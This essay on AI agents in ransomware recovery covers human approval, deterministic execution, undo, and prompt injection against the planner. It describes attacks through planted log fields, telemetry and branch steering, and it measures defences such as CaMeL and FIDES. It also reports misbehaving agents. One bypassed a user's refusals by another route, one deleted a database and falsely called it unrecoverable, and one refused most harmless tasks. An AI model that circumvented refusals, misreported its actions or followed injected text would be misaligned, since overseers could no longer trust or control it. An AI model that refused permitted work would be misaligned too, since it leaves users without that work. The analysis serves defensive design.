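Dev Rishi, Rubrik's general manager for AI, goes further and argues that the usual combination of fixed guardrails and human approval breaks down for agents. According to the summary in TWIML AI's *Why AI Agents Break the GenAI Security Model with Devvret Rishi* (2026), he argues that agents act at machine speed across many systems and can find surprising ways around controls. Rules written in advance can't cover everything they might do, and reviewing their requests one at a time can become "security theater". He favours monitoring agents as they run, using small language models to enforce policies, and being able to reverse damage. Rubrik sells products for all of this, but according to its product page, its own recovery AI asks for approval before every change.

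The evidence on repeated prompts supports him. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee in that study refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

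Rishi's argument applies less well to a recovery that separates planning from execution, because the model can't try another route once the executor has started. Such a recovery also involves only a few large decisions, spread over many hours, so an approver can give each one proper attention. Rishi is right that rules written in advance won't cover everything, but that is a reason to keep a person involved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every failure beforehand, so people need to judge whether an agent's actions are appropriate while it works.

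A person may also know something that no system recorded and no validator could have supplied. A manager might remember that a colleague was in the office on Tuesday afternoon, when the colleague's account logged in from abroad. That would move the estimated date of the break-in from Thursday to Tuesday.

Companies say they want people to approve risky actions. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, interviewed 25 technology and security leaders, 19 of whom had agents in production. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports that all 19 kept a person involved whenever an agent took a high-risk action. But only four of the 25 had rehearsed an incident involving AI, and *AI cyber resilience and the trust gap* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) notes that this count includes partial exercises. The interviews focused on agents that have legitimate permissions but make mistakes,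 which a permission check can't catch. The sample is small, but it suggests that many companies rely on an approval step they have never tried in an emergency.

Approval steps seem to be rarer in ordinary automation. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, studied 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform for building automated workflows, and found that steps requiring a person's approval were relatively uncommon. This is consistent with theCUBE's survey, because the templates most commonly use a language model to write text, which often carries little risk, and a company can add an approval step after copying a template. But a company that uses a template unchanged may have no approval step.

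### What the approver needs to see

An approver needs more than a list of steps to judge a plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. People who accepted a wrong answer often gave as their reason that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A tidy recovery plan could reassure an approver in the same way, even if it is based on the wrong break-in time.

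The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The result is tentative because the study had only 12 participants.

Requiring reviewers to identify a plan's assumptions may help more than displaying them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions before they could continue, and others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, and it didn't increase mental effort. But participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company shouldn't choose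 an approval screen by asking users which they prefer.

The approver also needs to see effects, not commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the incidents. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but gives no hint of what the script contains. For the plan that wrongly restores Thursday's backup, a useful approval screen might look like this:

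```
restore:          database, from Thursday 01:00
replaces:         nothing in production yet
break-in time:    Thursday 09:00 (estimate)
evidence:         first alert, Thursday 09:00
missing:          all logins before Thursday 08:00
alternative:      Tuesday 01:00, loses 48 more hours of work
checks passed:    format, permissions, order, live state, policy
checks not run:   search for new administrator accounts
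earlier drafts:   3 rejected
last chance to
discard:          before traffic moves to the restored systems

Before approving, enter the earliest time at which the intruder
could have been inside, and how you know:
```

Ordinary software should fill in as much of this as possible. It can work out which hours the logs cover and which checks ran, whereas a model might leave out a gap it failed to detect.

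An approver can't answer the question at the end with a click. Trying to answer it will show them that the alert gives only the time somebody noticed the intruder, and that the records of earlier logins are missing. The obvious next step is to look for another copy of those records, perhaps at the company's internet provider or in a cloud service that keeps its own logs, before spending 8.5 hours restoring Thursday's backup.

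## How the procedure is executed, interrupted and undone

Once someone has approved the plan, the executor runs it without consulting the model again. Execution is deterministic if the plan, the inputs and the responses recorded so far always lead to the same next step:

next step = f(plan, inputs, responses recorded so far)

In the invented company, the executor would call the incident lead if the database failed its consistency check and go on to the application if the database passed. Both runs are deterministic because the same response always leads to the same branch.

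The executor is deterministic, so it always acts the same way on the same responses from other systems, but those responses can vary between runs. The restore could take six hours instead of five, or fill the clean room's disks. Two runs of the same plan can therefore end quite differently, but the team can trace the difference to a particular response in the log.

Under this definition, a deterministic procedure can still involve a language model. Temporal's workflow engine, which runs multi-step procedures and tracks their progress, requires a procedure's code to make the same calls in the same order whenever it gets the same input. Developers may call a language model in a separate step if the engine records the answer. That answer then counts as another response, and the code can branch on it. A vendor could therefore truthfully describe a recovery as deterministic even if a model chose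 every step. A customer who wants no model involved in execution has to ask about that separately.

### Why setting the model's randomness to zero isn't enough

Setting a language model's temperature to zero is one way to try to make its output repeatable. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should, in principle, always produce the same text.

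In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

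Rounding can make a language model give different answers to the same request. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. A program that starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts before adding, it gets 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities on a busy server and a quiet one. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, which affects the rest of the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips running the model also affect the output. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can redirect a long chain of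 thought. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still described the problem as current.

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices, doesn't help here because it controls the sampling but not the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Companies that run their own models can make the arithmetic repeatable. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of additions independent of the batch of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes another method.

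Even a perfectly repeatable model returns the same plan only for exactly the same prompt. One extra line in the logs changes the prompt, and the new plan may not resemble the old one. Saving the approved plan and running the saved copy avoids this problem because the model has to write the plan only once.

### The executor's loop

For each step, the executor goes through the same routine:

```
choose a step whose dependencies have all succeeded
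read the state of the systems, and log it
if a precondition fails:  stop and call a person

log the intent:   step, settings, attempt number
act:              run the catalogue action
log the result:   the response, or "no response"
test success, and log the outcome

if the step succeeded:                     continue
if a retry is safe and attempts remain:    retry
if the plan includes a compensation:       compensate, then stop
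otherwise:                                 stop and call a person
```

The executor logs the state it read because the next branch depends on it. It logs the intent before acting because a crash could otherwise leave an unrecorded change. If the log contains an intent but no result, the restarted executor has to check whether the step happened.

### A crash at hour 4

Suppose the executor crashes four hours into the recovery, when the identity service is back and the database is two hours into a five-hour restore. Assume that a half-finished restore is useless. Without a log, the team restarts everything, and the recovery ends at hour 12.5. With a log, the team restarts only the unfinished restores, so the database is ready at hour 9, the application at hour 10 and the website at hour 10.5.

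Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains how an engine resumes a procedure after a crash, a technique known as durable execution. A worker, the process that runs the code, starts the procedure again from its first line and compares each command with the log, rather than reloading a snapshot of the crashed program's memory. When the code reaches the identity service, the engine finds that step's result in the log and returns it without restoring the service again. For the database, the log contains a start but no result, so the engine has to run that step again. It then executes the remaining steps normally.

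This replay works only if the code makes the same choices the second time. In Temporal's example of a faulty procedure, the code draws a random number to decide whether to wait four hours. It draws 84 in the first run and waits, but draws 14 during the replay and skips the wait. The command no longer matches the log, so the replay can't continue. Reading the computer's clock causes the same problem, so a plan that branches on the time of day has to get the time from the engine, which logs it.

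By default, Temporal treats a mismatch as a temporary fault and keeps retrying until someone fixes the code. A recovery could hang this way without being marked as failed, so the team needs an alert for runs that stop making progress.

The log saves only two hours in this example, because only the identity service was finished. If the crash came at hour 7.5, halfway through restoring the application, the recovery would end at hour 9 with a log and at hour 16 without one. How quickly the engine notices the crash can matter even more:

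| What the company has | When the database restore resumes | When the recovery ends |
|---|---|---|
| No log, so everything starts again | Hour 6, from the beginning | Hour 12.5 |
| A log | Hour 4, from the beginning | Hour 10.5 |
| A log, with progress saved every half hour | Hour 4, with at most half an hour lost | Hour 9 at the latest |
| A log, but only the time limit reveals the crash | Hour 9, from the beginning | Hour 15.5 |

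The last row is dangerous because the engine's server can't detect that a worker has crashed in the middle of a step, so it waits for the step's time limit, according to Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures*. The database restore began at hour 2 and the company's plan allows seven hours for it, so the executor wouldn't call the database administrator until hour 9. Even if she restarted the restore immediately, the recovery would end three hours later than if someone had noticed the crash at hour 4 and restarted the whole recovery.

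A heartbeat, a regular signal that the step is still running, solves this. If the signal is missing for, say, a minute, the engine can treat the attempt as failed without waiting for the seven-hour limit. Temporal's *Long-Running Activity* describes how heartbeats can also save progress, so that a new attempt continues from the last checkpoint. The third row of the table depends on this saved progress and on backup software that can resume a partial restore.

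### Retrying a step that may already have happened

If a worker finishes a step but crashes before reporting it, the log has no result and the engine runs the step again. According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, the engine guarantees that it will record a retried step as completed only once, but the step itself may run several times.

A step is safe to repeat if it is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Restoring Tuesday's backup is idempotent if the executor empties the server first. Resetting the administrators' passwords to new random ones isn't, because the second reset would invalidate passwords that the team had already received. For payments, the usual solution is an idempotency key, a label unique to each payment and reused on every attempt. The payment service ignores a second request with the same key. The executor can't provide this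 protection alone, because the service has to check the key.

Some steps should not rerun automatically. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two modes for its engine. By default, the engine starts a step without waiting for confirmation that the start has been logged, and reruns the step if it is interrupted. In the stricter mode, the engine waits for that confirmation and reports an error after an interruption. The developer must also turn off retries, or the engine may still repeat the step. Together, these settings run a step at most once, not "exactly once" as AWS promises, because a crash between the log entry and the action leaves the step unexecuted. A person therefore still has to check whether it ran.

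*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI agents cope with this problem. The agents carried out 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or wiring money. The researchers then repeated each run but dropped the confirmation after the outside service had made the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of the normal runs. When they simply retried after a lost confirmation, they recovered in only 21% of the cases where the normal run had succeeded, and 58% of all runs duplicated a change.

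Adding idempotency keys raised the recovery rate only to 33%, because just three of the 12 services checked them. When the researchers made every service check the keys, the rate rose to 97%, with no duplicates. Two much smaller Llama models had reached 43% with plain retries. That comparison is shaky because it covers only 12 tasks, but it gives no reason to expect a better model to solve the problem. A fixed executor loses confirmations in the same way, so a company should find out which of its services check keys before it lets any software retry.

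Recovery depended heavily on when the fault struck. When it struck before anything had changed, every method recovered about 78% of the time. When it struck halfway through a change, plain retries and ordinary keys never worked on the four tasks tested. Checking the state before retrying worked 26% of the time, and all of those successes came from one task, in which the agent could see that a new version of a service was already running. In another task, a lock file left by the interrupted attempt blocked the retry, and the agent had no way to clear it.

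The database restore at hour 4 is also a half-finished change. If the action catalogue has no action for deleting the partial copy, the restarted executor may be unable to begin the restore again, however good its log is.

### Locks, time limits and plan versions

When a step exceeds its time limit, Temporal can start another attempt while the first is still running. Temporal discards a late result from the first attempt, but it can't undo changes that attempt has already made. If the step is a restore, both attempts could write to the same database and ruin it.

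The executor needs a lock that allows only one restore of each system at a time. Temporal rejects a second run with the same identifier, which stops two operators from launching the same recovery twice. It wouldn't stop them from launching two plans with different identifiers that both restore the same database, so the lock has to be on the database itself. An engineer who starts a restore by hand can still bypass the lock, because it restrains only software that checks it.

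The crash at hour 4 might have stopped only the executor, while the backup software kept restoring the database. The restarted executor should then find the running job and wait for it, so that the recovery still ends at hour 8.5 as planned. This requires the catalogue to include an action for looking up running jobs.

Changing the plan during a run causes subtler problems. If someone reorders the steps in a running procedure's code, the replay no longer matches the log, and Temporal reports an error. But the replay compares only each step's type and identifier, not its settings, so Temporal would not report an error if someone changed the recovery point from Tuesday to Thursday. Steps that had already started would keep the old value and later ones would use the new one, so the company could end up with an identity service restored from Tuesday's recovery point and a database restored from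 Thursday's.

The safest arrangement is to give the whole approved plan to the executor as an input. Temporal logs the inputs when a run begins and uses the logged copy in every replay, so a later edit can't slip in. To change the plan, the team would stop the run and start another with a new version number, after new checks and a new approval. *AstronOS* (2026), a design for long-running agents, has a related safeguard for changes that arrive late. It accepts a proposed change only if the change is still valid for the current version of the system's records. (A plan can also go out of date without anyone editing it, which no version number will reveal.)

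### Compensating for finished steps

A step can fail after earlier steps have made changes. Databases usually avoid leaving partial changes by using transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. But a transaction that runs for hours can hold up others who need the same data. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of shorter ones, called a saga, so that other work can run between them. The database system guarantees that either the whole series completes or compensating transactions amend what the partial run did.

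To return to production, the executor could open a network path from the restored systems to production, move customers to the restored website and then turn on the payment job. If the payment job failed to start, the executor would work backwards, sending customers to a maintenance page and then closing the network path. Any orders that customers had placed in the meantime would still be in the database, and somebody would have to fulfil or refund them.

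Compensation therefore undoes a step's effect without restoring everything to its earlier state. To cancel an airline booking, software subtracts one from the current number of passengers. If it restored the number from before the booking, it would leave out everyone who had booked since. *AI Resilience Part 5* (2026), from the backup software vendor HYCU, similarly warns that reversing an AI agent's wrong change to a sales record can overwrite what a salesperson has added since.

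A compensation can also fail. For example, if the firewall has stopped responding, the network path might not close. Sah and colleagues include failures during compensation in their classification but didn't test them. Like any other step, a compensation needs its own success test and a person to call if it fails.

### A cloud-repair agent that undoes its mistakes

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built undoing into a system of AI agents that repair cloud services. A model chooses the commands during the repair, so this system doesn't separate planning from execution. Ordinary software, however, decides which agent may act and when to undo its work. It measures the state of the service with a score:

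severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. Before each repair attempt, the system records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands while a lock keeps the other agents from changing anything. If the severity at the end is no higher than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo program reverses the commands, starting with the last.

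In one example, the severity starts at 15. The agent shuts down a service, which raises it to 24, and installs a faulty update, which raises it to 30. The system then undoes both changes, and the severity returns to 15. In another example, the agent installs a good update. The severity rises to 22 before falling to 11, and the system keeps the update. An agent required to lower the severity with every command could not have made the second repair.

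Chen and colleagues prove that the severity after any attempt never exceeds the original level, because each attempt either ends no worse than it began or returns the system to where it began. The proof depends on the undo restoring the earlier state exactly, so the software blocks commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. They acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when applications keep their own state or interact with outside systems, and that the software's rules may miss some destructive commands.

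With GPT-4o, the system solved nine of 13 repair problems in one benchmark, compared with six for the best competing agent. It solved two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could retry but not undo its changes. Most of the benefit therefore came from undoing failed attempts so that each retry started from the original fault. The system took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 223 for that competitor.

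The sample is small and GPT-4o is now old. A second benchmark gives weaker support. The system solved nine of its 18 problems, but in eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected software. A restart would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, recommends safety properties that allow agents' actions to be rolled back, but cites only this work in support.

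The severity score would be a poor test of whether a cyber-recovery succeeded, because a compromised backup that started normally would pass. An executor built on this design would also need to include the security inspections described earlier in its success test.

### Steps that nobody can undo

Undo and compensation both have limits, and some steps in a recovery lie beyond them.

| Step | What the company can do afterwards | What it may never get back |
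|---|---|---|
| Restore a system into the clean room | Discard the copy | The hours it took |
| Pay an invoice twice | Ask for a refund | The money, if the supplier refuses |
| Wipe an infected server | Rebuild it | Evidence that nobody copied first |
| Send customer data to the wrong recipient | Ask the recipient to delete it | Control over any copies |
| Let a backup expire | Look for another copy | The data, if there isn't one |

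Veeam's *What Is AI Rollback?* recommends letting easily reversed actions run automatically and requiring a person's approval for irreversible ones. Requiring approval is sensible before wiping a server or releasing data, but it doesn't help with an expiring backup, which can be lost while the system waits for approval.

The invented company keeps seven nightly backups. If the nightly job keeps running after the attack, it will delete Tuesday's clean copy at 01:00 the following Tuesday, 94 hours after the encryption began. The new backups that replace it may contain only encrypted files. If the executor stops on Friday night and the person it calls doesn't answer until Monday, most of that time will have passed, and the job will already have deleted Monday's copy, which is the fallback if Tuesday's fails inspection. The plan should therefore suspend the deletion of old backups before any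 step that could make the executor stop, as Commvault's Arlie Recover does with the first of its five actions.

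## What happens when attackers can write what the planner reads

Once the executor is running an approved plan, an intruder's text can't add a step to it, because the executor doesn't take instructions from text. The planner is more exposed because, to draft the plan, it has to read logs, file names and messages from systems that the intruder controlled. The intruder can plant text in them so that the model treats it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. A planner that follows planted instructions might propose deleting old backups or connecting the clean room to production.

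### Evidence that the intruder helped to write

Even an accurate log can contain an attacker's words. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, built an AI investigator that uses nine fields from each entry in AWS's log of requests to its storage service. AWS determines seven of these, including the time, the network address and the account. Whoever makes the request supplies the other two, the file's name and a description of the requesting program, and AWS copies both word for word.

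Manivannan and Alharthi recommend shortening those two fields, marking them as data, and keeping their raw text away from the software that links records. Their prototype does only the last, and they consider the other two essential before anyone uses such a system for real work.

In tests described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), planted telemetry (the measurements and logs that systems produce) led AI agents to compromise the systems they were managing. Cleaning the telemetry according to its known structure blocked the attacks without hurting the agents' normal work.

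An intruder can also mislead a planner without giving it any instruction. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that chooses software libraries by their record of success. An attacker sends false reports that the safe libraries are failing, and the agent starts recommending a malicious one. Forged evidence like this would also fool a human programmer who relied on the same data. An injected instruction probably wouldn't fool a person, because an investigator who found a file name addressed to an AI system would treat it as a clue.

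At the invented company, an intruder who erased the record of Tuesday's login could steer the team to Thursday's infected backup. The intruder could also plant false evidence of a break-in more than a week earlier. All seven nightly backups would then seem compromised, and the company might pay the ransom even though it had a clean backup.

### Planning before reading

The main defence against injected instructions is to fix the steps before the model reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant commits in advance to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add another step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email contains.

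Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. Data that arrives during the work can select a branch already in the plan, but it can't add a new one. Code that calls no model at run time, like most of what Trooskens and colleagues generate, has the same property.

A planner can write much of a recovery plan this way. It can order the five systems without opening a log, because the order comes from a dependency table that predates the attack. It can also write the steps for restoring, inspecting and approving without logs, because those steps are the same whichever backup the team uses.

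The recovery point is the exception, because the team has to read the evidence to choose it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data contain. Restoring "the right backup" is not data-independent. *PlanGuard* (2026), which uses an isolated planner to check an agent's actions, has the same difficulty when the agent is asked to pay a bill contained in an email. The planner can confirm that paying is the right kind of action, but it cannot independently check the amount.

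A company can reduce the problem by having the model write two plans before it reads any evidence. The first plan only collects and compares records to estimate when the break-in happened. The second restores the systems and leaves only that time to be filled in. Injected text then can't change the steps in either plan, though false data can still change the estimated time.

This arrangement suits an attack that follows a familiar course. If the recovery team finds in the logs that the intruder altered the templates for rebuilding servers, it needs steps that are in neither plan. The team would have to stop and write a new plan, this time knowing what the evidence contains. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes a similar point about software engineering, where agents have to keep inspecting results and changing their approach.

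### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, is the best-known system built on this idea. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A trusted planner reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program.
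2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return in variables that the planner never sees.
3. When a step has to make sense of untrusted text, the program passes it to a second, quarantined model that can't use tools.
4. The interpreter tracks which values came from which sources, and checks them against security rules before each action.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits email, an agent hijacked by prompt injection can send stolen data in a plausible message. Unlike ordinary permissions, a rule about where the data came from can block that message and let others through.

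The tracking has a flaw that matters for recovery. Suppose the program contains these lines:

```
recovery point = Thursday 01:00
if the logs show an intruder before Thursday:
    recovery point = Tuesday 01:00
```

If the intruder has erased the earlier evidence, the last line never runs. The recovery point keeps its value from the first line, and the interpreter may still label it as trusted even though a doctored log determined that value. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their extension of CaMeL inherits this weakness.

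FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner see trusted results and hides only the rest. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything computed from trusted and untrusted data together counts as untrusted. In the invented company, the labels might look like this:

```
order of systems    dependency table from before the attack    trusted
backup times        write-once backup records                  trusted
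break-in time       extracted from the logs                    untrusted
recovery point      newest backup before the break-in          untrusted
```

Software checks the labels before any action with consequences. The company could require trusted values for the system and the destination, and have a person confirm the recovery point because it is labeled untrusted.

### Letting only facts through

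A planner that sees no evidence is of limited use in an investigation. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let a quarantined model pass on whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry an instruction. Their software-repair agent never sees the bug report, only the type of bug and the numbers that identify the suspicious files and lines. FIDES can make a similar exception for narrow answers.

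For the company, a quarantined model could read the login records and return a time, an account number from the staff list and a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Using a separate model for each log would be safer, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for files, so that an injection in the file server's log can't affect how a model reads the login records.

How the software then combines the answers matters as much as their format. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent turns each product review into scores and uses the median, which one dishonest review can barely change. But a recovery team is looking for the earliest sign of the intruder, so its software has to take the minimum, and a single false entry can make that time as early as the forger likes.

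### What the defences cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, with five models from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5. The two strongest models were Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers used a version of AgentDojo, a standard test with instructions planted in emails, web pages and files, to measure attacks. They measured CaMeL's effect on ordinary work with 112 tasks about industrial equipment, such as finding the sensors relevant to an overheating compressor.

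| Defence | Successful attacks, all five models | Tasks lost, all five models | Successful attacks, two strongest | Tasks lost, two strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | none | 0.8% | none |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 0% | 13.4 points |
| CaMeL across the whole team | 0% | 24.8 points | 0% | 14.3 points |

The defence still looks worthwhile for the strongest models, although it seems to make them fail many tasks while preventing very few successful attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. But the planted instructions came from a fixed collection, and a ransomware group has time to adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt had some success against every leading model tested. When a task fails during a recovery, a person usually has to take over, whereas a successful injection could destroy the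 company's last clean backup.

When CaMeL was applied to each agent separately, the attacks that got past it all crossed from one agent to another. One agent kept the untrusted text away from its own planner but included it in a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. A recovery system would have this weakness if one agent summarised the logs and sent the summary to the planner as ordinary text. The version of CaMeL that protects the whole team of agents sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached to the data.

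Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. In some cases an agent couldn't find records for the requested period, returned records for a nearby one, and the program carried on. The company's plan could fail the same way, without any attacker, if it requested Tuesday's logins and received Thursday's, so it needs to check that the dates match.

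Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the AgentDojo tests, perhaps because it detected signs of a security test. The evidence in a real recovery is full of signs of attack, so a company should find out beforehand whether its planner will read that evidence.

Costa and colleagues report better results for FIDES, though with older models. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its security rules were on, and none of the planners they tested was safe with the rules off. With GPT-4o and the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same rules, which restrict that planner once it has read anything untrusted. With the rules off, hiding data lowered FIDES's performance by 6.3%.

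CaMeL reduces an agent's performance more when the plan has to cover more situations in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept up to 57% of an unprotected agent's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, but 28% with one attempt. A team that can rehearse several plans in a clean room might benefit somewhat from extra attempts, but each full restore takes 8.5 hours.

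### False facts in the right format

None of these designs can verify that a well-formed fact is true. "Thursday 09:00" is a valid time even if it is the wrong one, and Jacob and colleagues exclude bogus inputs from the attacks they try to stop. Limiting how much information gets through doesn't help much either. Choosing one of seven backups takes less than three bits (log₂ 7 is about 2.8), and that choice largely determines whether the recovery succeeds.

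*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) found the same limit in a different defence. Its software blocks an action if the target came from untrusted text and isn't among the task's legitimate targets. The injections that got through steered the agent towards legitimate values, so the software didn't block them. It wouldn't block Thursday's backup either, because that is also a legitimate value.

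Attackers can also use false data to control which branch of a plan runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, misleading content on the screen made an agent follow a branch that was already in its plan. If a recovery plan automatically fell back to Monday's backup whenever a scan reported malware, an intruder could use a false report to make the company lose another day's work. In the plan described earlier, the incident lead decides whether to fall back.

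Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the web page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, but attacks got past both defences. The attacker could influence the page's code as well as its appearance, so the two weren't independent sources. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI in IT operations, recommends checking telemetry against independent measurements. In a recovery, that means checking it against records the intruder could not have changed.

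### Which records the company can rely on

Nobody can alter or delete an immutable backup for a set period, even with a stolen administrator password. But immutability protects a record only after it has been written, so an immutable backup can still be infected.

| Fact the planner needs | Best source | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When each backup was made | The backup system's write-once records | The backup may be infected |
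| Whether a backup has changed since | A digital fingerprint stored when it was made | The intruder may have changed the data beforehand |
| When each account logged in | A copy of the login records outside the company's network | The intruder may have used an employee's password |
| What the logs contained each night | The log files inside each immutable backup | The intruder may have erased entries before the backup ran |
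| Which systems depend on which | A table approved before the attack and kept offline | Somebody may have left out a dependency |
| What happened on a server after the break-in | The server itself, treated as a lead to check | Almost anything |

Old log files in the backups could solve the company's worst problem. If the backups include logs, Wednesday's should contain Tuesday's entries, even if the servers keep only one day of logs. To keep the 14:00 login out of that backup, the intruder would have had to erase it within 11 hours, before the backup ran. Deleting entries on Thursday would have left more evidence, because software could compare the copies from before and after the deletion and list what was missing.

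The planner can draft this comparison before it reads any evidence, and ordinary software can run it. The company also needs a rule for sources that disagree. If it accepts the earliest sign of a break-in from any source, one forged entry can rule out every backup. If it requires two sources to agree, the intruder can hide a real break-in by erasing one of them. Neither rule is safe enough to apply automatically, so a person has to decide, and the approval screen should show who could have altered each source. Before giving up a week of backups, that person should be suspicious of a sign that appears only on a compromised server and in none of the older copies that should contain it.

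## What the record explains to operators, auditors and regulators

The person who approves a recovery plan can question the team that prepared it. Auditors and regulators may review the same recovery months later, with only what the company saved. Vendors tell customers that their designs will hold up to that scrutiny. Commvault promises that all agent logic in AI Studio, now called Agent Studio, will be "visible and explicitly saved before deployment", with "no black-box behavior". It presents this as a way to meet companies' explainability requirements. Rubrik advertises that every action its AI takes is "auditable and attributable".

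Ahlawat and Lawrence, in *The Ceiling on AI Autonomy Isn't Intelligence. It's Recovery*, set a higher standard. Ahlawat is Commvault's chief technology and AI officer, and Lawrence is a strategist at Microsoft. They argue that once software acts on its own, explaining it means reconstructing its whole sequence of decisions and actions, including the context it used and what changed as a result. They want more than "a raw log", and they admit that almost nobody can do this yet. (Commvault sells products to fill that gap.)

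They also point to the Replit accident described earlier, in which the agent wrongly reported that nobody could recover the deleted database. An agent's account of its own actions is just more generated text, so ordinary software should write the log.

### Four questions about one restore

Suppose the invented company's incident lead approved the plan to restore Thursday's backup, despite the missing login records. The executor's log for the database might look like this:

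```
Fri 12:00  state    identity service accepts logins; clean room isolated
Fri 12:00  check    Thursday 01:00 is before break-in (Thursday 09:00): passed
Fri 12:00  intent   restore_backup: database, Thursday 01:00, clean room
Fri 17:00  result   restore complete
Fri 17:10  test     database starts, no consistency errors: passed
```

The executor followed the plan exactly, and the company now has a compromised database in its clean room. An investigator would want to know four things about the incident.

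| Question | Answer in this case | Does the execution log answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What was done? | The executor restored Thursday's backup into the clean room | Yes |
| Which rule permitted it? | A backup must be older than the break-in time in the plan | Yes, if the company also saved that version of the rules |
| Why this plan? | The planner treated the first alert as the break-in | No |
| Was it right? | No, the intruder got in on Tuesday | No |

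Commvault's and Rubrik's promises mostly concern the first two questions. A saved workflow shows what the software will do, and an attributable log shows what it did and on whose authority. Neither shows why a model proposed those steps. Answering the last question requires evidence from outside the log, such as a copy of Tuesday's login records found at the company's cloud provider.

Separating planning from execution makes the third question smaller. An agent that picks each action as it goes makes a new decision at every step, and an investigator has to account for all of them. Here the model made its choices in one draft before anything ran, so there is one prompt and one output to study. In TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution*, the engineer Varun Raj makes a similar case. He calls the trail from context to decision to action "execution lineage",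 and notes that a team can use it to analyse a decision without repeating the actions in production. If a language model made the decisions, the trail contains what went into the model and what came out, but not what happened in between, so Raj overstates its value when he says it provides clear evidence of how the system made its decisions.

### What to save

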